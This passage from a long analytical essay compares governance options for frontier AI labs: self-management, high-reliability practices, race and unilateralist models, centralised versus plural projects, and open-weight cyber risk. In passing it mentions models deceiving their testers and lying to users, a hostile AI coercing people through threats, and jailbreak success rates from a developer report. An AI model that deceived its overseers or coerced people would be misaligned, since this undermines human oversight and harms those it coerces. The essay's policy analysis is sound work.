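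Under all of these rules, the run goes ahead if nobody objects. Advisers may stay silent because they all examined the plan and found it safe, or because the testers left the question of theft to the security staff, who assumed that the testers would warn them if the model was worth stealing. The advice process requires the researcher to ask for advice, but it doesn't give anyone the job of proving that the run is safe.

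The people with most to lose from a lab's decisions are not among its advisers. The finished model could be used to break into a hospital's records, for example, but nobody at the hospital works at the lab or has heard of the project. When a nursing team rearranges its night shifts, nearly everyone affected can join the discussion. A frontier lab can't consult the public in the same way, so its staff would be accepting risks on behalf of other people.

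### The record of companies that tried it

Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-nursing organisation, is the most impressive example. Jos de Blok, a former nurse, founded it in 2006. The scoping review *Implementing Buurtzorg-derived models in the home care setting* reports that it had more than 10,000 nurses and assistants in 850 teams. Teams of up to 12 decide among themselves which patients to take and how to share the work. Regional coaches advise them, and a small back office handles finance and administration. Buurtzorg (2025) puts its overhead at 6.7 per cent of costs, compared with an average of 16.9 per cent at similar organisations. Its staff give it a score of 66, against 4 for the rest of the sector, on a scale that subtracts the percentage of critics from the percentage of enthusiasts.

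These are Buurtzorg's own figures, but others have found that it uses fewer hours of care than its competitors. The savings are less certain. In 2015 the consultancy KPMG calculated that Buurtzorg's home care was cheap, but that its patients cost about the national average once hospital, doctors' and nursing-home bills were included. The work also suits small teams. Each serves about 50 patients in one neighbourhood, so a nurse's mistake usually harms one person, and colleagues soon hear about it. Most team members are registered nurses, whose training and professional duties are set outside the team.

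Morning Star, a Californian tomato processor, employs 400 to 2,400 people depending on the season and holds 30 to 40 per cent of the North American market. Its workers negotiate written agreements with the colleagues who depend on their work. When Chris Rufer, the founder, wanted a new strategy, he explained it to the whole company by video link and asked everyone for advice. But Rufer also owns the company, which gives him authority that no agreement between colleagues can remove.

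Holacracy has a weaker record. The online shoe shop Zappos adopted it for about 1,500 employees, and around 18 per cent left. Zappos had offered severance pay to anyone who wanted to go, so some may have left for other reasons. The United Nations University's *AI Organizations Without Managers* attributes the difficulty to coordination, which moved from managers to "endless governance meetings" and procedural negotiations. Zappos later softened the system. The online publishing platform Medium gave up holacracy in 2016. Its managers said that large projects across several circles were hard to coordinate and that keeping written records of everyone's duties took too much time.

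Laloux's evidence leaves out most failures of this kind. He explained in *The future of management is teal* (strategy+business, 2015) that he looked for organisations that had worked in a Teal way for at least five years and chose the 12 most advanced. A company that dropped self-management after three years could not qualify. One of the 12 is holacracy, which is a management system rather than an organisation. Two others, AES and the technology firm BSO/Origin, had gone back to conventional management after a change of chief executive or owner. The sample can show that self-management is possible, but not how often it works.

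Target Teal, a group that favours self-management, also criticises the theory behind the book. Laloux took his stages from the writer Ken Wilber and extended research on how individuals mature to the history of humanity, without citing any anthropologists or historians. Some hunter-gatherers seem to have organised themselves much as companies at Laloux's latest stage do. If the theory is wrong, the advice process could still be useful, but a lab that adopted it would have no reason to think it was moving to a higher stage of management.

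The power company AES is the best comparison with an AI lab because mistakes at power stations can kill people. By 2000 it had 40,000 employees in 31 countries and about 100 people at headquarters. It had no central safety department. Teams of 15 to 20 handled their own safety and maintenance, and volunteers from other plants did the internal audits.

In June 1992, before AES had removed most of its layers of supervision, nine technicians at a plant in Oklahoma conspired to falsify water tests that went to environmental regulators. According to CBN's *Dennis Bakke*, two anonymous staff surveys had shown no sign of it. The technicians said they had been afraid of losing their jobs. This baffled Bakke, who believed he had built a company where people could tell the truth. He cut his own pay by 30 per cent and, as NH Business Review's *Ex-AES CEO now puts his energy in education* reports, let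 the technicians keep their jobs. Companies with strict hierarchies have falsified tests too, so the case does not prove that self-management caused the fraud. But trust did not expose it either, and a lab that relied on its researchers' goodwill for its dangerous-capability tests would have the same weakness.

AES also had to act quickly in a crisis. When its share price collapsed after the fall of Enron in 2001, Bakke suspended the advice process for a few decisions, mainly which plants to sell. He announced the limits of the exception in advance and put Bill Luraschi in charge of those decisions, a young lawyer whom nobody suspected of wanting to keep the power. This was a sensible way to handle an emergency, but senior executives centralised decisions anyway, and Bakke resigned in June 2002.

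### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason why neither central nor dispersed control may be enough for some technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he classified systems by two properties. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack to pause and try something else.

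Complex systems need dispersed authority, because when a valve and a warning light fail together in a way no manual covers, the people beside them need freedom to investigate. Tightly coupled systems need central authority, because everyone has to carry out the right response at once and one person's improvisation may ruin another's. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs operators who are free to experiment and also obey immediately. Perrow thought no organisation could manage this, so such systems would have serious accidents however hard people tried, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power.

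| Interactions | Coupling | Authority that suits it | Perrow's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Loose | Either kind | Most manufacturing |
| Simple | Tight | Central | Dams |
| Complex | Loose | Dispersed | Universities, research firms |
| Complex | Tight | Both at once, which Perrow thought impossible | Nuclear plants |

A frontier lab spans more than one row. Its models are complex, since their developers often can't explain why they behave as they do. But a researcher testing a new training method on a small model has time to stop and think, much like a scientist at a university. Even a large training run lasts for weeks and leaves saved copies, so engineers can halt it and return to an earlier point. Coupling becomes much tighter once a model can act on live computer systems, because it can take thousands of steps while a person is reading the first warning. Theft of a model's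 weights is also tightly coupled, since nobody can recall the weights after a thief has copied them.

The danger can therefore change during a single project. The researcher's run begins as an experiment she can interrupt, but it may end with a model that can break into other companies' computers. If a lab used one form of authority throughout, it would be the wrong one for part of the project.

### Aircraft carriers and a sewage works

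Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought some organisations had avoided Perrow's dilemma. In a 1987 paper they described flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crews land jets about a minute apart on a crowded, moving deck loaded with fuel and weapons. Many of the sailors are very young and most move on within a few years, yet serious accidents are much rarer than these conditions would suggest. Carriers became a standard example of a high-reliability organisation, one that runs hazardous operations with unusually few serious accidents.

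An aircraft carrier has a strict formal hierarchy, but during flight operations authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and senior officers may defer to an experienced petty officer. Even the most junior sailor on deck must stop a landing that looks unsafe, without asking permission, and nobody punishes a false alarm. When the danger has passed, the usual ranks apply again. Central and dispersed authority can coexist if they apply at different times and to different decisions.

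This gives some support to a narrower version of self-management than Laloux's. The sailor may stop a landing on her own judgement but may not start one. The advice process does the reverse, which is unsuitable for dangerous work, because one person can start something over everyone's objections and none of the objectors can stop it. Carriers also have a hierarchy that authority can return to, and their crews constantly drill procedures that the navy has refined over decades of accidents.

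Critics of the research point out that a carrier can suspend flying, which makes it less tightly coupled than a reactor. The Berkeley researchers also picked organisations with good records, so their choice of cases is open to the same complaint as Laloux's. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the American nuclear forces, which also had an apparently excellent record, and found a series of near-accidents. A carrier crew also learns soon after a landing whether it was safe, but a lab may not discover for months that a model can do something its testers missed.

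A capable team that manages itself with little outside contact can fail badly, as happened at the Nut Island sewage plant in Boston Harbor. The roughly 80 people who ran it were devoted to protecting the harbour, but Stormwater's *Nut Island Effect* (2016) recounts how they released 3.7 billion gallons of sewage into it in 1982. Paul Levy, who later ran the regional water authority, blamed a breakdown in communication. Because the crew rarely asked for help, distant managers left them alone, and the crew made up their own rules for coping with failing equipment. Some of those rules hid how bad things had become.

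The crew had skill, commitment and freedom from interference, much as Laloux recommends. They lacked an outsider who regularly checked the water and had the power to act on the result. A close-knit team of AI researchers could go wrong in the same way, for instance by coming to accept a test that often fails.

### Yudkowsky's case for command and secrecy

Yudkowsky (2022) calls for almost the opposite of a Teal lab in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He wrote it in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded and which published it in 2022 with few changes. He assumes that aligning AGI will be extremely difficult and that a single failure could kill everyone, so he asks what a project would need to have a reasonable chance of succeeding.

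His first dimension is trustworthy command, meaning that reliable people have legal and practical control of the project's work, including any AGI it is running. The second is research closure, the ability to keep discoveries within a trusted group instead of releasing them by default. The project also needs security good enough to defeat foreign intelligence agencies, a real commitment to the common good, and enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals. The last is an alignment mindset. Everyone has to expect the problem to be hard and dangerous, and someone who understands it deeply must have the technical control or influence to get new precautions adopted.

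Closure conflicts most directly with self-management. Laloux considers open information essential to a self-managing company, because people can't make good decisions or correct one another without it. The advice process also requires wider consultation for bigger decisions. In a lab, this would mean telling the most people about the most dangerous projects. A researcher who had found a way to make models far more capable would have to explain it to much of the company before using it, and any of those colleagues could leak it or take it to a rival.

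Central command also conflicts with the advice process, since a lab can't be sure of stopping a run if anyone may start another. But Yudkowsky's arrangement depends heavily on command being trustworthy. A commander who is overconfident or wants power is more dangerous in a closed project because fewer people know enough to object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's fear of AI-enabled coups applies to this kind of small group. Yudkowsky says what good command would achieve, but not how anyone would recognise it. MIRI stated in 2017 that it knew of no project that met all its conditions.

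The conflict over information is easier to reduce than the one over command, because a warning usually reveals little about how to build the model. Staff can be told, for example, that a model tried to deceive its testers or that a run went ahead without a security review. A lab could share reports of incidents and near misses with everyone and keep weights and key algorithms within a small group. That group would still need members who don't work for the project's leader, or secrecy would hide the leader's mistakes too.

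### What a lab could keep

Self-management works well enough for research that can do little damage. A lab could set a limit on computing power and a list of forbidden subjects, such as work on pathogens, and let researchers start anything else after taking advice. The training company Happy has a similar practice called "pre-approval", where managers agree to a solution before staff have worked it out, as long as it stays within clear guidelines. Polanyi's argument about the jigsaw applies here, since researchers who can see one another's results will usually choose their next experiment better than a director could. Someone outside the team has to set the limit and lower it as more efficient methods make small models more capable.

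Above the limit, researchers have to lose the right to proceed over objections. The consultancy LIVEsciences lets people make most decisions alone after taking advice, but it hires someone only if a panel of three agrees unanimously. A lab could be at least as strict about a training run that might produce a dangerous model. Holacracy's domains would also help, since large runs, access to weights and model releases could each belong to a named person or panel. The researcher would still write the proposal and collect advice, and a written record of that advice would later show who had warned of what.

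Laloux's model has no equivalent of the carrier's stop rule, but one is worth adding. If a two-day pause in a training run costs $2 million and only one pause in 50 prevents an accident, the rule pays for itself when the average accident would have cost more than $100 million, which is a low figure for the disasters that worry people most. If a colleague stops a researcher's run, someone other than that researcher should have the power to restart it, because she has the strongest reason to think the alarm was false.

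In a lab run this way, researchers would manage much of their own daily work, and a short chain of command would make a few dangerous decisions. The lab would also need a central safety team, which AES did not have, that can repeat other teams' tests, and some authority above the lab's leaders in case they are the problem.

Even this mixture relies on people doing the work. The LessWrong essay *Machine Organizations* argues that employees hold most of the power at companies like OpenAI because they can stop working at any time, and that this power will pass to AI models as they replace employees. A lab that gave every member the right to start an experiment would have to decide whether its models counted as members. It could safely let a model raise an alarm, but letting a model approve its successor's training would give it more freedom than any sailor has on an aircraft carrier's deck.

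## Whether more developers and wider access raise the danger

A lab that lets any employee pause a training run has to decide how many pauses it can allow while its rivals keep working. Supporters of a monopoly developer think extra rivals make every lab less careful. Naam and others who want many developers think a world with several capable labs is more likely to survive one lab's failure. Part of this disagreement is about probability, and a few simple models show which assumptions the answer depends on.

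### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

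A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while one with full enmity thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability if µ is 1, but only a fifth of that gap if µ is 5.

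Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all the teams choose the same safety level, which equals µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Extra rivals make each team less careful. Lowering its safety level improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the added risk matters to the team only if it wins, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows.

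When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take greater risks than strong ones. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at its advantage over the runner-up divided by enmity, because the runner-up then gains nothing by taking greater risks to overtake it. With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

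The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when enmity is 0.5.

| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When skimping on safety gives a team a large advantage, going from two teams to five raises the risk, whatever the teams know about each other's capabilities. When capability matters much more than skimping on safety, extra teams still raise the risk if capabilities are public, but they lower it slightly if each team knows only its own capability. In that last case only weak teams skimp on safety, and with more teams, the most capable one is less likely to be weak.

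Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. When neither of two teams knows its own or the other's capability and µ is 1, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from zero to 50 per cent. This supports plans that give rivals a stake in one another's success, such as Bostrom's proposal to sell shares in AI companies around the world.

More surprisingly, the teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Labs now publish test scores and outsiders rank their AI systems, so today's race is closer to the case where capabilities are public. This isn't an argument against audits, because the model has no regulator, and an auditor could report a lab's weak precautions to one without telling rivals how capable the lab's systems are.

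Nobody knows the value of µ for real AI research, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that only competition makes a team careless, so a team without rivals would choose total safety. A real government project might still rush to meet a political deadline. The model's race ends when one team wins, but in a plural world the other labs would carry on, each taking risks of its own but also able to help if the winner's system went wrong.

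### When one mistake is enough

The number of actors can matter even when nobody is racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes well-meaning people who can each take a step that affects everybody. Each person judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm, and it happens if even one of them is too optimistic. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, as plenty of other people could have done. The rabbits multiplied and became the country's most reviled pest.

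If each of N actors has probability p of wrongly going ahead with a harmful step, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 5 per cent, that chance is 5 per cent for one actor, 23 per cent for five and 40 per cent for ten. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful step, so the chance that at least one of four actors does so is about 50 per cent.

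The curse applies most clearly to publishing a dangerous model's weights. If nine labs decide that a kind of model is too dangerous to publish and a tenth publishes one, the other labs' caution achieves little. The curse applies less well to a training run inside one lab, because the lab may notice its mistake and stop before anyone outside is harmed.

By the same arithmetic, letting any one of several bodies stop a training run would block many safe ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example.

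Actors who know that others face the same choice can correct for the curse by sharing their evidence or by demanding more of it before they act alone. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a sole decision-maker should act whenever the expected benefit looks positive. With two actors, each should act only if it estimates the benefit to be at least 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to 1, on a scale where a typical error is 1. A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, stresses that the curse doesn't affect every group of independent agents. But a lab that raises its own standard of evidence loses time to any rival that doesn't, so the correction is hardest to make in a race.

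Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without everyone else's consent. Bostrom and colleagues accept part of this defence, agreeing that when a step really is beneficial, having many independent actors makes it very likely that someone will take it, even if several others are too cautious.

### When one discovery is enough

Finding a method that makes powerful AI safe would be a beneficial step of this kind. If each of five independent projects has a 20 per cent chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the curse, except that it gives the probability of a discovery instead of a mistake.

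Both results assume that labs succeed or fail independently. Frontier labs hire from the same small group of researchers, read the same papers and train similar models, so they may share blind spots. Suppose that half the time a common factor settles the outcome for all five labs, and that otherwise each succeeds or fails independently.

| Five labs | Fully independent | Half the time linked | Always linked |
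|---|---|---|---|
| At least one makes a mistake that each has a 5% chance of making | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| At least one finds a method that each has a 20% chance of finding | 67% | 44% | 20% |

If five labs always succeed or fail together, they are no more likely than a single lab to make a discovery or a mistake. But all five make any mistake at once, leaving no sound lab to help. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five go wrong is about three in ten million. People who worry about the worst lab and people who put their hope in the best one can therefore accept the same probabilities and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether one failure is fatal or the world survives as long as one lab gets it right.

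Davidson, who wrote Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) with Hadshar, took a hopeful view in a discussion of the paper. A critic thought one bad apple spoils the bunch, and Davidson suggested in reply that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible lab could find and share a way to align powerful models, or show by experiment that ordinary training makes models seek power. It could also show that a safe lab can make money, so others could not use lost profit as an excuse.

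The critic doubted that labs would give valuable methods to their competitors. The critic thought most of the safety research that labs had published was of little direct use in their products, so they lost little by sharing it. If a lab that finds a safe method shares it only half the time, the chance that at least one of five labs both finds and shares a safe method falls from 67 to 41 per cent. That is still twice the chance of a single project with the same odds of success, but the other labs also have to adopt the method. They are more likely to do so if it is cheap and works on their own models. It also has to reach them before one of them causes a disaster.

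The critic thought a shared solution to alignment would have a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for strong experimental evidence of danger and 20 per cent for better company policies. Davidson expected the good apple to matter more for the next few years but accepted that this could reverse once AI could design weapons able to end the world. When the two sides later returned to the question, the critic had become more pessimistic because companies had released models that blatantly lied and customers had used them anyway. The defence of several projects had also narrowed to the claim that two were probably better than either one or six.

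A single project could get some of the benefits of redundancy by having several teams try different methods, but it is unclear whether its managers would keep funding the unfashionable ones. One participant in the discussion argued that research on nuclear fusion slowed after funders concentrated on a single design, the tokamak, at the expense of others that might have been better. Another replied that fusion first needed better magnets, materials and electronics. The example shows how one organisation's choice can lead a whole field to make the same mistake, though it doesn't settle the question.

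### One Western project or several

Davidson and Hadshar's comparison also covers the politics of merging the labs, which these models leave out. They define a centralised project as one organisation that trains all the most advanced Western models, after either the existing projects merge or all but the leading one close. They use "Western" to mean mostly American. Labs that need the same agency's approval for large training runs would still count as separate projects.

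A merger would end the race between American companies. Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow that race and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry can also improve safety, as when companies look for faults in one another's models or customers prefer a model they can trust. Critics in the discussion had seen little such competition. One added that rules strict enough to control the race would amount to centralisation anyway. Davidson and Hadshar's definition distinguishes regulation from centralisation, because a regulator with the power to forbid a training run does not own the model that the run produces.

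Pooling American chips in one project could ease or intensify the race with China. It might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own labs or trying to slow the American project, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. A project that politicians had created to beat China would also be hard to stop at the crucial moment. Davidson and Hadshar expect the race to intensify.

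Davidson and Hadshar also mention that a merged project might be slow and bureaucratic. One commenter thought this would slow AI progress massively, and that this was the most important consideration because it would leave more time to work on safety. Davidson and Hadshar replied that untargeted bureaucracy also makes people worse at their jobs, including those working on safety. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where they also posted *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Xavier O'Rourke argued that a single project would probably be less well run than the best of several competing companies. Thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and debugging determine how fast a lab moves, and it is harder to tell which managers make them well when there are no competitors.

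A single project might not be more secure than several labs. It would have fewer systems to defend and the government's best help, but it could also employ more people than the labs it replaced. In Davidson and Hadshar's example, three labs with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000, any of whom might be a spy. An all-out American effort might also convince China to do almost anything to steal the weights.

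Critics replied that several labs are only as secure as the weakest of them. One critic illustrated this with made-up numbers. If a thief has a 50 per cent chance of robbing a single project and a 33 per cent chance of robbing each of three labs, the chance of robbing at least one of the three is 70 per cent. The thief's chance against each lab would have to fall to about 21 per cent for the three together to be as safe as the single project.

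Another critic objected to comparing the two arrangements on the same date, because a merged project would probably have the stronger model by then and so attract more thieves. If the models were equally capable, this critic expected that thieves would have the same incentive to steal either one and that a single project would be better protected. Davidson and Hadshar's side answered that China would learn from the merger itself how much the United States thought was at stake.

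Davidson and Hadshar also thought that what mattered was whether each lab was secure enough, not whether it was as secure as a single project would be. In the discussion, they expected the American government to be able to protect between two and five projects to the second-highest level of a five-level scale, and perhaps to the highest. If so, the weakest-link argument counts against having a dozen frontier labs but much less against having three. Those levels are very demanding, though, and they say they are not security experts.

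Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralising development in a single project is probably harmful on balance, mainly because they fear concentrated power. A single project would have no rivals with the skill and motive to expose its abuses. It would also be closer to the president, whose attention several labs would otherwise have to share. Requiring the project to license its models to other companies would be a weaker safeguard than competition, because a government can repeal such a rule, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive. Davidson and Hadshar call their conclusion very uncertain, and they think how well either arrangement is designed matters more than which one is chosen.

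This conclusion is reasonable if the risk from badly aligned AI is fairly low. They estimate that risk at below 10 per cent and acknowledge that many people put it higher. Someone who thinks each frontier lab has a one-in-five chance of building a system that kills everyone would accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for fewer labs.

### Whether access helps attackers or defenders

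The number of labs is only part of the question, because one lab can give millions of people a capable model by publishing its weights. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" gives a general reason to worry about this. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For instance, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, some people would, and nobody could undo the discovery. The hypothesis is that progress will eventually produce such a technology, and that it will then almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become much better at policing individuals and acting together.

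Bostrom's argument requires only a few people to be dangerous. If one person in a million wants to cause a catastrophe, a tool with a billion users reaches a thousand of them. How much harm they can do depends on how well everyone else can use the same tool to defend themselves. Naam argues that wide access makes society more resilient, but this assumes that defence can keep up with attack. That assumption would fail if somebody invented what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

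The critic who doubted Davidson's good apple applied the urn to AI itself, arguing that each new AGI is a draw, some draws are misaligned, and more projects mean more draws. The critic also thought a hostile AI would have the advantage over a friendly one with similar resources, because people are easy to kill and give in to threats against those they love. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that more projects also mean more attempts to get alignment right. They worried most about a misaligned system if it was the only powerful one, and less if there were also powerful aligned systems.

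Computer security provides the best evidence so far on attack and defence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks unaided. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers a much harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

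Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, the progress since April is remarkable. But a test of attack can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because a company could run the same model against its own network and repair whatever it found.

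*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had recorded 100,222 newly published software flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar figure for flaws that AI had found. It also reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping the people who look for flaws more than the people who exploit them.

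If the share stays the same while the number of flaws found rises, attackers have more usable flaws. At 1.4 per cent, 48,150 flaws would give them about 670 usable ones, and 100,222 would give them about 1,400. If AI had helped defenders find flaws without helping attackers, the share should have fallen by about half. It stayed the same, which suggests that exploitation has grown roughly as fast as discovery, though security companies may also have become better at detecting attacks.

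Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses narrower counts and supports the same conclusion. Woollacott (2026) gives the main figures in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August 2026, to 10,740. Attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month over that period, up from 10.5 in 2025. Attacks on flaws that defenders did not yet know about rose more slowly, from eight a month to 11. More than half of the increase in exploited flaws therefore seems to have come from flaws that were already public, as one would expect if AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

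None of these figures measures damage. Fixing 10,000 minor flaws may matter less than missing one that lets a criminal into every hospital in a country, and a flaw counts as exploited whether it has one victim or a million. The figures do show that attackers had not overwhelmed defenders by the autumn of 2026. But they mostly predate the models that broke into AISI's hardest network, so they are weak evidence of what will happen once criminals have comparable tools.

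How soon criminals get such tools depends largely on open-weight models. In 2025, these were six to ten months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that the gap has since narrowed to four to seven months. Open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match older closed ones and are much cheaper to run. If the gap stayed the same, open models as capable as the models AISI tested in December would appear around April to July 2027. AISI warns against such extrapolation because its comparison does not show whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

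A company that keeps its weights private can do more to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that on tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, a user who made eight would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI can watch for repeated attempts and apply stricter limits to risky accounts. A developer can't do this with a downloaded copy, and the user can remove its safeguards. However, a downloaded copy may also protect a small hospital that can't send its records to an American company, so banning open weights would also hurt defenders.

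Defenders can use the time between a capability's first appearance and its arrival in open models to repair their systems, provided they get early access. Many small companies that need the protection most will not manage this in four months. Giving defenders the strongest models first and delaying the release of weights would use this time better than either immediate publication or a permanent monopoly.

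Defence is likely to be harder in biology than in software. A programmer can write a fix once and send it to every affected computer overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop and make, and health workers must then give it to people one at a time. Even if defenders turned out to have the advantage in computer security, that would be weak evidence that models able to design pathogens are safe to publish.

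### What would change the answer

Davidson and Hadshar would be more inclined to favour a single project if they found that the government could secure one project well enough but not several, or that regulation couldn't restrain the race between American labs. They would also reconsider if China turned out to be unable to speed up in response to a merger, or if somebody designed checks that a project with enormous power could not ignore. They would give more weight to having fewer labs if the danger from misaligned AI, or from the spread of world-ending weapons, proved greater than they think.

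Supporters of a single project should change their minds if labs regularly adopted one another's safety methods even when this slowed them down, because one lab's discovery would then protect the rest. Evidence that independent labs catch dangerous faults that a model's own developers missed would also weaken the case for merging. The case would be weaker still if a government project cut corners despite a comfortable lead over its rivals, because the race model rules that out.

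The months after open models reach the level of AISI's December tests will be particularly informative about the risks of open weights. If defenders then have the same tools and the number of serious break-ins stays flat or falls, the case for keeping such models closed will be much weaker, at least for hacking. If break-ins multiply among organisations that had the tools and several months' warning, people who want wide access will have to explain why the next capability would be different. That result would count against publishing weights but not justify a monopoly, because several labs can each keep their weights private.

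## Whether dispersed power stays dispersed and accountable

Having several labs instead of one protects people only if the labs stay separate and each depends on someone who could leave it. Neither condition is guaranteed to last, because companies merge, small organisations come to rely on large ones, and a dissatisfied customer may have nowhere better to go. The Ostroms found many small centres that governed well, but a frontier lab serves far more people than a village irrigation system, and size can change how leaders behave.

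### How large a group can keep its leader honest

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models this effect as a simple game. Each player can act alone or join a group and let its leader decide. A player who acts alone pays a fixed cost every round, which might represent a licence or a monitoring system. A group splits a single such cost equally among its members, including the leader. The other members also bear a loss from giving up control, and the leader can exploit any of them by taking a fixed amount from them each round. Members can leave only at set intervals, like customers waiting for a contract to end.

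In the main example, the shared cost is 1, the loss of control is 0.6, and the leader gains 0.4 per round from each exploited member. The game has a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, and members can leave after every fifth round.

A player who acts alone bears a cost of 1 per round, so a group is worth joining if membership costs no more than that. In a group of two, each member bears half the shared cost plus 0.6 for the loss of control, or 1.1 in total. In a group of three, the total falls to about 0.93, so three is the smallest group worth joining. More generally, if κ is the shared cost and ℓ the loss of control, a group of m players is worth joining when m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ).

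The upper limit depends on how much a leader loses when one member leaves. Exploiting one member for five rounds earns the leader about 1.96, after allowing for the chance that the game ends early. The member then leaves, and everyone who remains bears a larger share of the cost. In a group of seven, the leader's share rises from 1/7 to 1/6, or by 0.024 per round. The leader can expect about 95 more rounds after the first five, so it loses about 2.26 from the departure, more than it gained from exploitation. In a group of eight, the share rises only from 1/8 to 1/7, so the leader loses about 1.70 and still comes out ahead.

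The general condition is m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L)). Here α is the chance that an exploited member notices and leaves, δ is the chance that the game continues after each round, L is the number of rounds between chances to leave, and d is the leader's gain per round. In the example, α is 1 and the right-hand side is about 48.5, so the condition holds when m is 7, because m(m − 1) is 42, but fails when m is 8, because m(m − 1) is 56.

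Groups of three to seven are therefore worth joining and small enough for the threat of exit to restrain the leader. Thirty players need between five and ten such groups. A single group of 30 would spread the cost across the most people, but its leader would have little reason to fear losing any one member. This extends the argument from Los Angeles, where different services suited public bodies of different sizes. Even if every service suited the same size, the leader of a large body would still have less reason to worry about any one person leaving.

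The table changes one number at a time and keeps the rest of the example as it was.

| Change to the example | Smallest group worth joining | Largest group that exit restrains | Leaders needed for 30 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 5 to 10 |
| Chance of exit falls to 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| Chance of exit falls to 0.25 | 3 | 4 | 8 to 10 |
| Members can leave after every round | 3 | 16 | 2 to 10 |
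| Members can leave only every 20 rounds | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Loss of control rises to 0.9 | 10 | 7 | No number works |

Halving the chance of exit reduces the largest accountable group from seven to five. The chance would be 0.5 if, for instance, members noticed exploitation only half the time but always left when they did. Customers of AI labs may be worse off, because it is hard to tell whether a model's advice favours the company that made it. Long contracts also make it harder for them to leave.

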